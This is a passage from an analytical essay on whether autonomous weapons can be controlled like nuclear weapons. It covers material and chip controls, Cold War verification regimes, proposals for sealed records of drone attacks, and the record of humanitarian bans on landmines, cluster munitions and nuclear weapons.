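No ingredient of an autonomous weapon is comparable to plutonium. Small armed drones consist of motors, batteries, cameras, circuit boards and explosives, and all but the explosives are also found in consumer goods. The scarcest material is probably the rare-earth magnets in the motors, since China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. But a small drone needs only about 20 grams of magnets, and an electric car can contain a kilogram, enough for 50 drones. A government therefore could not ration magnets for weapons without accounting for those in every car.

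Factories that make autonomous weapons are no easier to control. The 1946 consultants described America's uranium separation plants as "huge and bulky in the extreme" and said they used enormous amounts of electricity. By contrast, workers can assemble small drones in a rented workshop. Autonomous ships and large missiles need big factories, but those factories look much the same whether or not the weapons choose their own targets.

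Chinese companies dominate the market for small drones and their parts, which could make supply easier to control. Beijing has restricted exports of some of them since 2023, but both sides in Ukraine continued to obtain Chinese components, and Ukrainian firms began making more of their own. Such controls would also restrict all drones, including those that people pilot and those that spray crops, rather than only autonomous weapons. Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning every small armed drone, however simple its software. That would be a clear rule, but Russia and Ukraine now depend on these weapons and would have to give up millions of them.

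A treaty on autonomous weapons would also lack the NPT's reward, which was access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1968 a government that wanted a reactor needed help from one of a few countries, which could demand safeguards in return. Almost anyone can already buy civilian drones and image-recognition software, so there is little to offer in exchange for accepting limits. Access to the most advanced AI chips could be a partial substitute, because few companies can make them. It would appeal to governments that want large data centres, but not to those that only want cheap drones.

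### Chips, trained models and missile-style controls

Chips look like the best substitute for uranium as a material to control, since they are physical objects and only a few firms can make the best ones. Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls on them could work even if some chips leaked through, because training the largest AI models takes thousands of them. The United States has restricted sales to China on this basis since October 2022.

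This reasoning does not apply to weapons that each run a small program on a single chip. A smuggled shipment of 1,000 suitable chips is too small to train a leading AI model but large enough to equip 1,000 drones. Ukraine's military intelligence reported that the V2U, the Russian drone that can reportedly select targets, used an American Nvidia processor despite sanctions on Russia.

Progress in software also makes fixed limits on computing obsolete. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. That is 12 halvings, so developers in 2021 needed about one four-thousandth as much computing as in 2012. A limit that stopped developers from training an image-recognition program in 2012 would have been useless long before 2021.

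Controlling the trained model is harder still. If a country gives away 8 kg of plutonium, an accountant can see that the stock has shrunk, but copying a model leaves the original untouched, so nothing is missing. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of Meta's LLaMA, a language model that leaked onto a public forum in 2023 despite the company's attempts to limit access. A model that recognises vehicles is much smaller than LLaMA and easier to pass on. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly contrasts nuclear weapons, which governments guard closely, with AI, which private companies develop and others can often replicate fairly easily.

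Missile export controls are a better model for larger weapons. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime are strictest about missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for 300 km. They also control drones with a range of 300 km and a smaller payload, including many of the long-range attack drones used in the Ukraine war. Lamberth and Scharre count the regime among informal agreements that have had some success. Its members could treat target-selection software as a reason to refuse a sale, or demand that the buyer promise not to pass the weapon on.

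Such controls would not cover small weapons like the Kargu-2, which has a range of only a few kilometres. Their effect also depends on which states join. China and Iran are not members, and Russia, a member, now mass-produces an attack drone based on an Iranian design. Export controls could still delay the spread of the most capable autonomous weapons to armed groups and poorer states, but the delay would be shorter than for nuclear weapons.

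### Whether two classes of member would be acceptable now

A treaty modelled on the NPT would let some states keep autonomous weapons while the rest gave them up, but the two groups would be hard to separate. A nuclear explosion clearly shows that a country has the bomb, and only five countries had set one off by the NPT's cut-off date. The UN's 2026 characterization of autonomous weapons covers missile-defence guns and similar weapons that dozens of countries already own, so a cut-off based on it would let all of those countries keep them. A cut-off based on whether a state had used autonomous weapons to attack in war would require evidence that almost nobody has.

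Politics also favored a treaty more in 1968. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries and drafted much of the treaty together. Most other countries had no prospect of building a bomb soon, so they gave up little. A government that renounced autonomous drones today would be giving up weapons it could afford and that might matter in its next war. It would also know that the United States, Russia and Britain still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament. France and China, which made the same promise when they joined the NPT in 1992, have kept theirs too. India still refuses to join the NPT because it considers the treaty's two classes of members discriminatory, and it would probably object to a second treaty of the same kind.

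Supplier clubs avoid this problem because they don't need the consent of the countries they exclude. They can cause resentment for the same reason, and excluded countries can turn to other suppliers. States would find it easier to agree on keeping autonomous weapons from terrorists and other armed groups, since that rule would treat all states alike and leave governments' own arsenals untouched.

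## Verifying nuclear limits and verifying autonomy

The inspectors who check compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty weigh and count nuclear material. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals, each had to check finished weapons that its rival wanted to keep secret. They took nearly forty years to go from photographing missile silos to counting the warheads on individual missiles. An agreement on autonomous weapons would depend on what a weapon's software does, which is much harder to observe.

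### From satellites to inspectors

Under two agreements of May 1972, each government relied entirely on its own "national technical means", chiefly photographic satellites, to check the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

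*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that better satellites made SALT I possible. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, when satellite surveillance was less advanced. Missile silos are large and cannot move, so satellites could count them easily. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I did not limit warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union then added warheads to their missiles.

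The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Photographs were not enough to verify it, because many of these missiles were on launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", and Moscow refused. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies.

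The compromise limited factory monitoring to one site on each side. A sensor there showed whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe another instrument from the same treaty in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without opening the missile.

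The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty, and its inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile and withdrew in 2019.

### New START and its expiry

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the first of these treaties to count the actual warheads on each missile. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists the treaty's three limits.

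| What the treaty limited | Ceiling for each country | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic warheads | 1,550 | The actual number on each missile, and one for each bomber |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | One each |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | One each, including test launchers |

The last limit kept either side from storing hundreds of spare launchers that it could quickly load. The rule for bombers arbitrarily counted each one as a single warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons. A fleet of 50 therefore counted as 50 warheads but could carry at least 800. Negotiators accepted this because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count.

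The countries had to exchange figures on their forces within 45 days of the treaty's start and update them every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). Each missile carried a unique identifier. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its Votkinsk factory, so that American satellites could follow it. The two sides also shared data from up to five missile tests a year.

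Inspectors could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year to check the figures, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile or submarine base, they chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

Such a small sample is likely to catch only large violations. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, inspectors who picked ten missiles at random in a year would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. But a few extra warheads would make little difference between arsenals of this size.

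Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. According to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, Washington responded by withholding its own data and notifications. The U.S. Department of State (2025) reported that it could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2024. The United States could still watch silos and submarine bases by satellite, but it could not use satellites to count the warheads inside a missile.

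In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, along with its ban on interfering with satellites. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period passed without a new treaty. In late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

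On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and did not commit to limiting weapons. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

### How openness can expose weakness

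Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Covering the warheads during a count was one way to meet both requirements. Sometimes no level of openness meets both, and rivals may then keep arming even though a limit would leave both better off.

Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces between the world wars partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material, which a First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Limits on battleships were easier to agree on because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such large ships for years.

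Iraq had dismantled its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but it still obstructed inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either would have revealed how to attack him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had also penetrated the inspection teams. American officials nevertheless took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

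Iraq shows that a country may refuse inspections without having anything illegal to hide. The trade-off can also change. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s after concluding that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken their forces. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home can open the way to inspection agreements, which fits the Soviet Union after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

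### One drone with two programs

A hypothetical drone has a camera, a radio, a small explosive charge and a chip that recognises vehicles. It can run either of two programs. With the first, the drone shows a possible target to its operator and attacks only if the operator approves. With the second, it attacks without approval. Both programs need the same hardware, since the drone has to recognise vehicles to suggest them as targets.

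| What an inspector does | What this could show | How the owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Examines the drone's body, camera, chip and charge | Nothing that separates the two programs | No deception needed |
| Watches a test flight | Whether the drone waits for approval in that test | Switch on the other mode later |
| Reads the program | Whether the code requires approval | Install another program after the visit |
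| Compares the installed program with an approved copy | Whether they match that day | Install another program after the visit |

Armies would probably reject any inspection of their code as too intrusive. The code could reveal which vehicles a drone recognises, from how far away, and what camouflage confuses it. An enemy could use all of this, so the trade-off between openness and security is severe.

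The army would also give up these secrets for very little assurance. If 20 technicians each needed five minutes per drone, they could update 1,000 drones in a little over four hours. Checking in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously is therefore "virtually impossible", as the German physicist Altmann concedes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

Coe and Vaynman's model helps to explain why speed matters. In each period, a cheating state finishes the forbidden weapon with probability λ, and monitoring detects the attempt with probability τ. The chance of catching the state before the weapon is ready is τ(1 − λ). Suppose inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of noticing a violation in a given month. If a secret battleship has a 5 per cent chance of being finished that month, the inspectors have a 57 per cent chance of catching it in time. If a software update is 99 per cent certain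 to be finished, their chance is 0.6 per cent, and even perfect detection would raise it to only 1 per cent.

Another difference, according to Fujimoto and Benz, is that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as neutron counts, that experts on both sides can check against an agreed standard. No comparable measurement exists for what an AI system will do. Researchers have partly worked out how neural networks reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet give evidence that the whole field would accept.

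The two programs also create a problem for the UN's 2026 characterization, which depends on what a weapon is "capable of". If a quick update counts as part of a drone's capability, almost any drone that recognises targets is an autonomous weapon. If it does not count, a state can keep its drones outside the characterization until it installs the second program.

### Sealed records and operators' keys

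Inspectors could instead check after an attack whether a person ordered it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to do this without giving military secrets to a rival. Their treaty would permit remotely operated weapons as long as a person chose each target and ordered each attack. The checks would work as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon records when it fired.
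2. The station computes a "hash" of its record. This is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the record, but nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash and the time. The station also sends the hash to a glass box on the weapon.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
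5. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of certain attacks and checks that they still produce the same hashes.

Investigators could detect altered records, or a weapon that had fired before its station issued a command. They could examine attacks chosen at random or those that looked suspicious. If one attack in 100 were autonomous, a random sample of 300 attacks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

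A matching hash shows that nobody changed the record after the station sealed it, but the record might have been false from the start. A state could also keep unregistered drones with no glass boxes. In a later summary, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann would therefore add routine inspections and national intelligence, which they expect to reveal any secret programme large enough to threaten other states. Their expectation is more convincing for a new type of weapon, which needs extensive trials, than for an update to a drone already in service.

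A drone that destroys itself in an attack cannot return with its record, so Altmann proposes that it send the information to the control station first. But jamming can cut that connection. Even an honest army would often have incomplete records, and jamming could serve as an excuse for an army that withheld them.

Altmann considers the cost negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is probably true of a large drone that returns to base, but a secure recorder could noticeably raise the price of a small attack drone. Registering every small drone in a war like Ukraine's would also be a huge job. In 2024 Altmann was still calling for researchers to build the glass boxes, test them in simulations and study ways of cheating.

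The same scheme includes operator authentication. The operator and the responsible commander would each have a physical key containing an identity code, and the weapon would not work without these keys. They would help investigators find out who was answerable, and could stop an unauthorised person from using the weapon. The keys would resemble the coded locks on nuclear warheads.

A key shows that someone authorised the weapon, but not that they looked at the target. An officer could leave a key in the console all day, or use it to approve a name after 20 seconds, as Israeli officers described doing with Lavender. Gubrud and Altmann would set a much higher standard, requiring commanders to hold fire unless they had enough information to judge an attack without relying on a machine's assessment. The video could show how quickly an operator approved an attack, but investigators would have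 to infer how carefully the operator had considered it.

### Rules that cover both programs

A treaty could avoid the software problem by treating the two drones alike. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limits on features that outsiders can see and owners cannot easily change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because inspectors could not easily check which warhead a missile would carry.

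An inspector can measure a drone's size or look for a bomb bay, and a software update changes neither. But a size limit would allow small autonomous drones while banning large piloted ones. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, and Altmann would prefer it in principle, but about 40 countries already own them. Even that ban would be hard to enforce against small civilian drones, because a soldier can attach a grenade to one in minutes.

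Lamberth and Scharre also propose rules for behaviour that other countries can observe, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to another vessel. A ship's crew could report a violation without knowing anything about the software. This approach would not work for rules on how targets are chosen, because an attack by a piloted drone can look the same as an attack by an autonomous one.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring closer oversight of any system that meets two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning in a way that creates risks such as misidentifying targets or failing in unfamiliar terrain, and the machine learning must contribute to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a human oversees them.

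Both versions of the hypothetical drone would meet these conditions, so switching between them would not let its owner escape oversight. Systems that only advise people, such as Maven, could also meet them. The conditions are a sensible way to decide which systems need testing, but they would not help verify a ban on attacks without human approval, because inspectors would still have to find out which program the drone used.

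### Limits on chips and computing

Engineers could make the approval requirement harder to remove by building it into the hardware. Lamberth and Scharre suggest putting the code that enforces it in read-only memory or in a chip designed for one task. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips, and the owner would have to replace parts to change the requirement.

Replacing 1,000 chips takes longer than sending out an update, but a determined army could still do it, or connect a second processor that bypasses the first. Soldiers would also dislike fixed code. Drone units in Ukraine adapt their software quickly to new jamming and camouflage, so an army would want to be able to change at least the rest of the program. Inspectors would then have to check that the changeable part could not bypass the fixed code and fire the weapon.

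Lamberth and Scharre also suggest fitting each weapon with a device that alerts inspectors whenever its software changes. This would detect updates made after an inspection, but it needs technology that does not yet exist, and governments would have to accept permanent monitoring. It might also cause false alarms. An army that fixed a harmless software fault just before a war could appear to be preparing thousands of autonomous weapons.

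Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that computing power may be more closely related to risk in military systems than in civilian ones. Monitoring might detect the training of a very large model for planning a campaign. It would probably miss a small program that recognises vehicles, and it could not show whether a drone waits for approval, because that rule needs almost no computing power.

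### Investigating an incident

Investigators can use evidence that the state does not control. Altmann suggests interviewing witnesses and searching the internet, and lists some signs that an attack was autonomous. For example, a drone might react faster than a person could, or a swarm might split into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly direct.

These signs can justify a request for sealed records, but they are weak evidence on their own. Fast reactions may come from software that steers the drone after a person has picked the target. As with Russia's V2U, wreckage can show what hardware a drone carried but not necessarily whether a person chose the target.

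Investigation also depends on the cooperation of the state that carried out the attack, as the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike shows. A treaty could require states to hand over records and could count a refusal as a violation in itself. States would then have to decide what to do about a powerful country that refused.

### Whether a ban needs inspections

Supporters of a treaty point out that several weapons bans have held up well without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Lamberth and Scharre add that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions rely on states' own reports. On this view, states should not reject a rule just because they cannot check it perfectly.

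That is true, but these bans had advantages that a ban on autonomous weapons would lack. Armies had other ways to do the same job, so they gave up little. Victims' injuries can also be evidence of a violation, since a doctor can recognise the damage from a blinding laser or find glass fragments during surgery. A person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as a person killed by a piloted one.

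The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more worrying precedent. It still has no inspection system after decades of negotiation, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a huge secret weapons programme. Fujimoto and Benz consider it a close parallel to military AI, because in both fields many private organisations do the research and much of the work has civilian uses.

*Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) recommends informal commitments for technologies that nobody can count or inspect. Governments can agree on these commitments faster than formal ones and revise them as the technology changes. But governments can also abandon them more easily, and they rarely include a way to check compliance.

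Lamberth and Scharre think states comply mainly because they fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. This can work without inspectors if violations are visible. With autonomous weapons, a state might miss a real violation, or might mistake a quick attack by a piloted drone for one and abandon its own restraint. Sealed records could help even if they did not expose every violation, because a state that had kept to the rules could use them to answer a false accusation.

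## Humanitarian bans, from blinding lasers to nuclear weapons

A humanitarian ban is a treaty that prohibits a weapon because of the harm it does to people. Several such bans have no inspectors, and their supporters rely largely on stigma instead. Once enough governments have called a weapon unacceptable, using it may cause problems even for countries that never signed. Allies may refuse to store it, banks may stop lending to its makers, and officers may decide that it is not worth defending. The effect of stigma is hard to test, because a state that gives up a weapon may not have needed it.

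### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s, armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some were developing lasers that could blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland took up the idea of a ban in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held four expert meetings on what incurable blindness would do to soldiers and their societies. In October 1995 the CCW parties adopted a ban by consensus as the convention's fourth protocol. No army had used such weapons widely, though a Chinese company was already offering one for sale.

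Lamberth and Scharre point out that the protocol prohibits only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power. A range-finder that blinds someone by accident remains legal because it was not designed to do so. France and Germany wanted to outlaw deliberate blinding by any laser, but the United States and Britain insisted on the narrower rule.

The ban on blinding lasers has held so far, but it was easy to keep because most people already dreaded blindness and the United States dropped its early opposition.

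A test based on a weapon's purpose would work less well for autonomous weapons than for blinding lasers. A laser built to damage eyes needs suitable optics and a way to aim at people, so its design is evidence of its purpose. An army could say that it designed a drone to wait for an operator's approval, and examining the hardware would not disprove this.

### Three treaties made by vote

Supporters of the next three bans negotiated them in forums where no single country had a veto. The landmine treaty's current membership figure comes from ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and the figure for the cluster munitions treaty comes from the Danish aid organisation DanChurchAid.

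| Weapon | Treaty opened for signature | In force | Members in late 2026 | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmines | 1997 | 1999 | 162 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Cluster munitions | 2008 | 2010 | 112 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine, Türkiye |
| Nuclear weapons | 2017 | 2021 | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states and every other NATO member |

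### Landmines

In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within fourteen months and sign a treaty banning landmines, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. Only states that supported a ban had full voting rights in the talks that followed, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. Governments from 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997.

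The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of more than a thousand organisations, had built support for a ban. Doctors in war zones collected figures on mine injuries, and campaigners showed photographs of people who had lost limbs. Campaigners also answered generals who had defended mines as indispensable by citing studies suggesting that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars.

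Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must stop using and making mines at once, destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all.

Countries outside the treaty changed their behaviour too. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the campaign's research arm, found signs of active production capacity in only four non-members: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea. The United States also showed long restraint, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. It made no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

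The treaty does not fully explain this. The delivery to Ukraine broke a 32-year American moratorium on exports, which therefore began in 1992, five years before the treaty. At most, the treaty helped to sustain an existing policy.

Casualty figures are a poor measure of the stigma against mines. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News. Half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the mine ban treaty. But many of the Syrian casualties were civilians returning home after the war to land that was already contaminated, so these casualties are weak evidence of whether armies are still willing to lay mines.

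### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). All five cited the security situation in their region. A withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the country is in an armed conflict by then, and all five had left by 20 February 2026.

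Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war. It instead announced a suspension, which the treaty does not allow. The campaign's monitors found that it had been using mines.

Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of anti-personnel mines. Finland finished destroying a stock of about a million in 2015. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) reports that the country now plans to acquire another million.

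These departures are strong evidence against relying on stigma alone. All five countries had accepted the ban for years, but they changed their minds once they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined and was using mines in Ukraine. A government facing Russian autonomous drones could reject a ban on autonomous weapons for the same reason. Still, the five gave notice and waited six months instead of secretly stockpiling mines, so they took their legal obligations seriously while they were members.

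### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. After talks in the CCW failed again, Norway started a separate process in 2007. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) describes four ways this process differed from the CCW: governments committed to a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups.

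Members have complied very well with this treaty. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed case of a country using, producing or transferring the banned weapons after joining, and members have destroyed 179 million of the small bombs.

For some years the stigma also seemed to influence the United States. American forces removed their cluster munitions from Norway and Britain in 2010. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced that it would stop making them, saying the political climate made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. About a dozen countries have passed laws against investing in producers.

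Much of this has since reversed. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which is a member of the convention, all used cluster munitions in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

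Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025. The ICRC said that no state had ever withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty before. Forty-seven countries formally condemned the decision. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty has done real damage to the reputations of those who use cluster munitions. The condemnation damaged Lithuania's reputation too, but it did not change the decision, and a few months later Lithuania gave notice that it was also leaving the landmine treaty.

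### The nuclear ban

Supporters of a nuclear ban copied this approach. At three conferences in 2013 and 2014, in Norway, Mexico and Austria, governments and aid organisations discussed what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. The UN General Assembly then called a negotiating conference that could decide by vote. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, voted against. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* credits the shift in focus from deterrence to human consequences with making the treaty possible.

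The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans making, owning, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, as well as hosting another country's. It has not led any state to dismantle a warhead. The nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that they spent about $100 billion on them in 2024.

The treaty has had some smaller effects. In 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, decided to sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. In October 2020 the United States wrote to countries that had ratified the treaty, urging them to withdraw. American officials apparently thought the treaty could do some harm to their alliances or to the reputation of deterrence. But nuclear weapons manufacturers get their orders from their own governments, so they can do without a Dutch pension fund's investment far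 more easily than Textron could do without export customers.

### The nuclear taboo and its tests

A stigma against nuclear weapons existed long before the treaty. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence cannot fully explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The United States fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without using them, even though its direct opponents in Vietnam and Iraq had none to retaliate with. She traces how American officials came to see their use as unacceptable or politically impossible. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained to colleagues about the taboo and wanted to destroy it, which suggests he already felt constrained by it.

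Other scholars think leaders were mainly being prudent. Leaders may have feared setting a precedent or drawing in the Soviet Union, or doubted that the bombs would be much use against scattered troops. The historical record contains all these motives, so it is hard to tell how much the moral one mattered.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino looked for evidence of the nuclear taboo in American public opinion. They asked people to imagine a war that began when Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier. The United States could continue an invasion in which 20,000 American soldiers were expected to die, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender.

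| Attack on the city | Civilians killed | Share who preferred the attack to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | About 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | About 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | About 67% |

About 60 per cent said they would approve if the president used the bomb, even when it would kill 2 million civilians. The gap between the first and third rows suggests that some people objected to the nuclear weapon itself. But only about 11 people in 100 had this aversion, far fewer than the word "taboo" implies.

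In an earlier experiment, reported in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Sagan and Valentino asked respondents about a strike on a terrorist laboratory. When nuclear and conventional missiles were equally likely to destroy it, only about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear option. When the conventional missiles were half as likely to succeed as the nuclear ones, about half did.

Tannenwald's account is mostly about officials, who have longer to think than survey respondents and have to answer to allies, so the surveys do not refute it. They show, however, that a president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon could probably find public support, at least at first. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that support fell when people read vivid descriptions of the consequences. This gives campaigners some reason to keep describing those consequences.

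Autonomous weapons lack the history that helped to create the nuclear taboo. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what the bomb does, and each decade without a nuclear attack has made another harder to justify. Navies have used automated guns for decades with little public concern, and drones that choose their own targets have probably already killed people without shocking the public as those bombings did.

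### From the nuclear ban to killer robots

Beatrice Fihn directed ICAN during the treaty negotiations and accepted its Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. She later founded Lex International, which promotes international law and campaigns for rules on autonomous weapons. After the Geneva conference of November 2026, she called its decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

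Many other people and groups have moved between campaigns. Human Rights Watch helped to found the landmine campaign in 1992 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots two decades later. Jody Williams, who shared a Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine ban, was prominent in both. The British group Article 36 coined "meaningful human control" and also worked for the nuclear ban. Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) describes the nuclear and killer-robot campaigns as parts of the same humanitarian effort.

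The campaigners brought their methods with them. They again talk about victims more than military balance, look for medium-sized states to lead, and supply diplomats with research and draft language. Some also want to take the talks out of the CCW, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans did. This experience is valuable, but it could lead campaigners to treat autonomous weapons too much like earlier weapons.

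### Whether a function can carry a stigma

The German political scientists Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, see a weakness in the argument that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate. The argument worked against landmines because no mine can distinguish a child from a soldier. But software improves, and if the objection to an autonomous weapon is that it cannot recognise civilians, the weapon becomes acceptable once it can.

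Their deeper objection is that autonomy is a function, not an object like a landmine. Engineers can add it to almost any weapon, and operators can switch it on for one part of a mission and off for the next. Campaigners could hold up a mine and say that nobody should own one, but they cannot do that with a mode of operation. An autonomous attack also leaves no characteristic injury, such as a lost foot or a burned retina, that photographs could make notorious.

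Rosert and Sauer would therefore replace the ban on a category of weapons with a positive duty to keep people in control. They would also base the case on human dignity, arguing that a machine which selects someone to kill treats that person as an object. This argument would still apply if the software improved. But its defenders need to explain why being killed by an algorithm is a greater insult than being killed by an artillery shell fired at a map coordinate. They can say that a person at least decided to attack that place, but a commander who launches a loitering munition also decides where to send it.

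Existing bans already regulate functions, so the contrast between objects and functions is less sharp than it looks. The landmine treaty covers mines that explode when a person approaches or touches them. A Claymore, a small mine that fires steel balls in one direction, is therefore legal when a soldier sets it off by hand but illegal with a tripwire, in which case no person decides when it fires. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly permits many toxic chemicals in industry but forbids them as weapons.

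States can write a ban on a weapon's function, but it is harder to stigmatize the use of that function. Stigma depends on knowing whom to blame, and investigators would rarely be able to prove whether a drone was operating autonomously. The ICRC's proposed rule against autonomous weapons that target people would at least be easy to explain to the public.

### A strict treaty or a broad one

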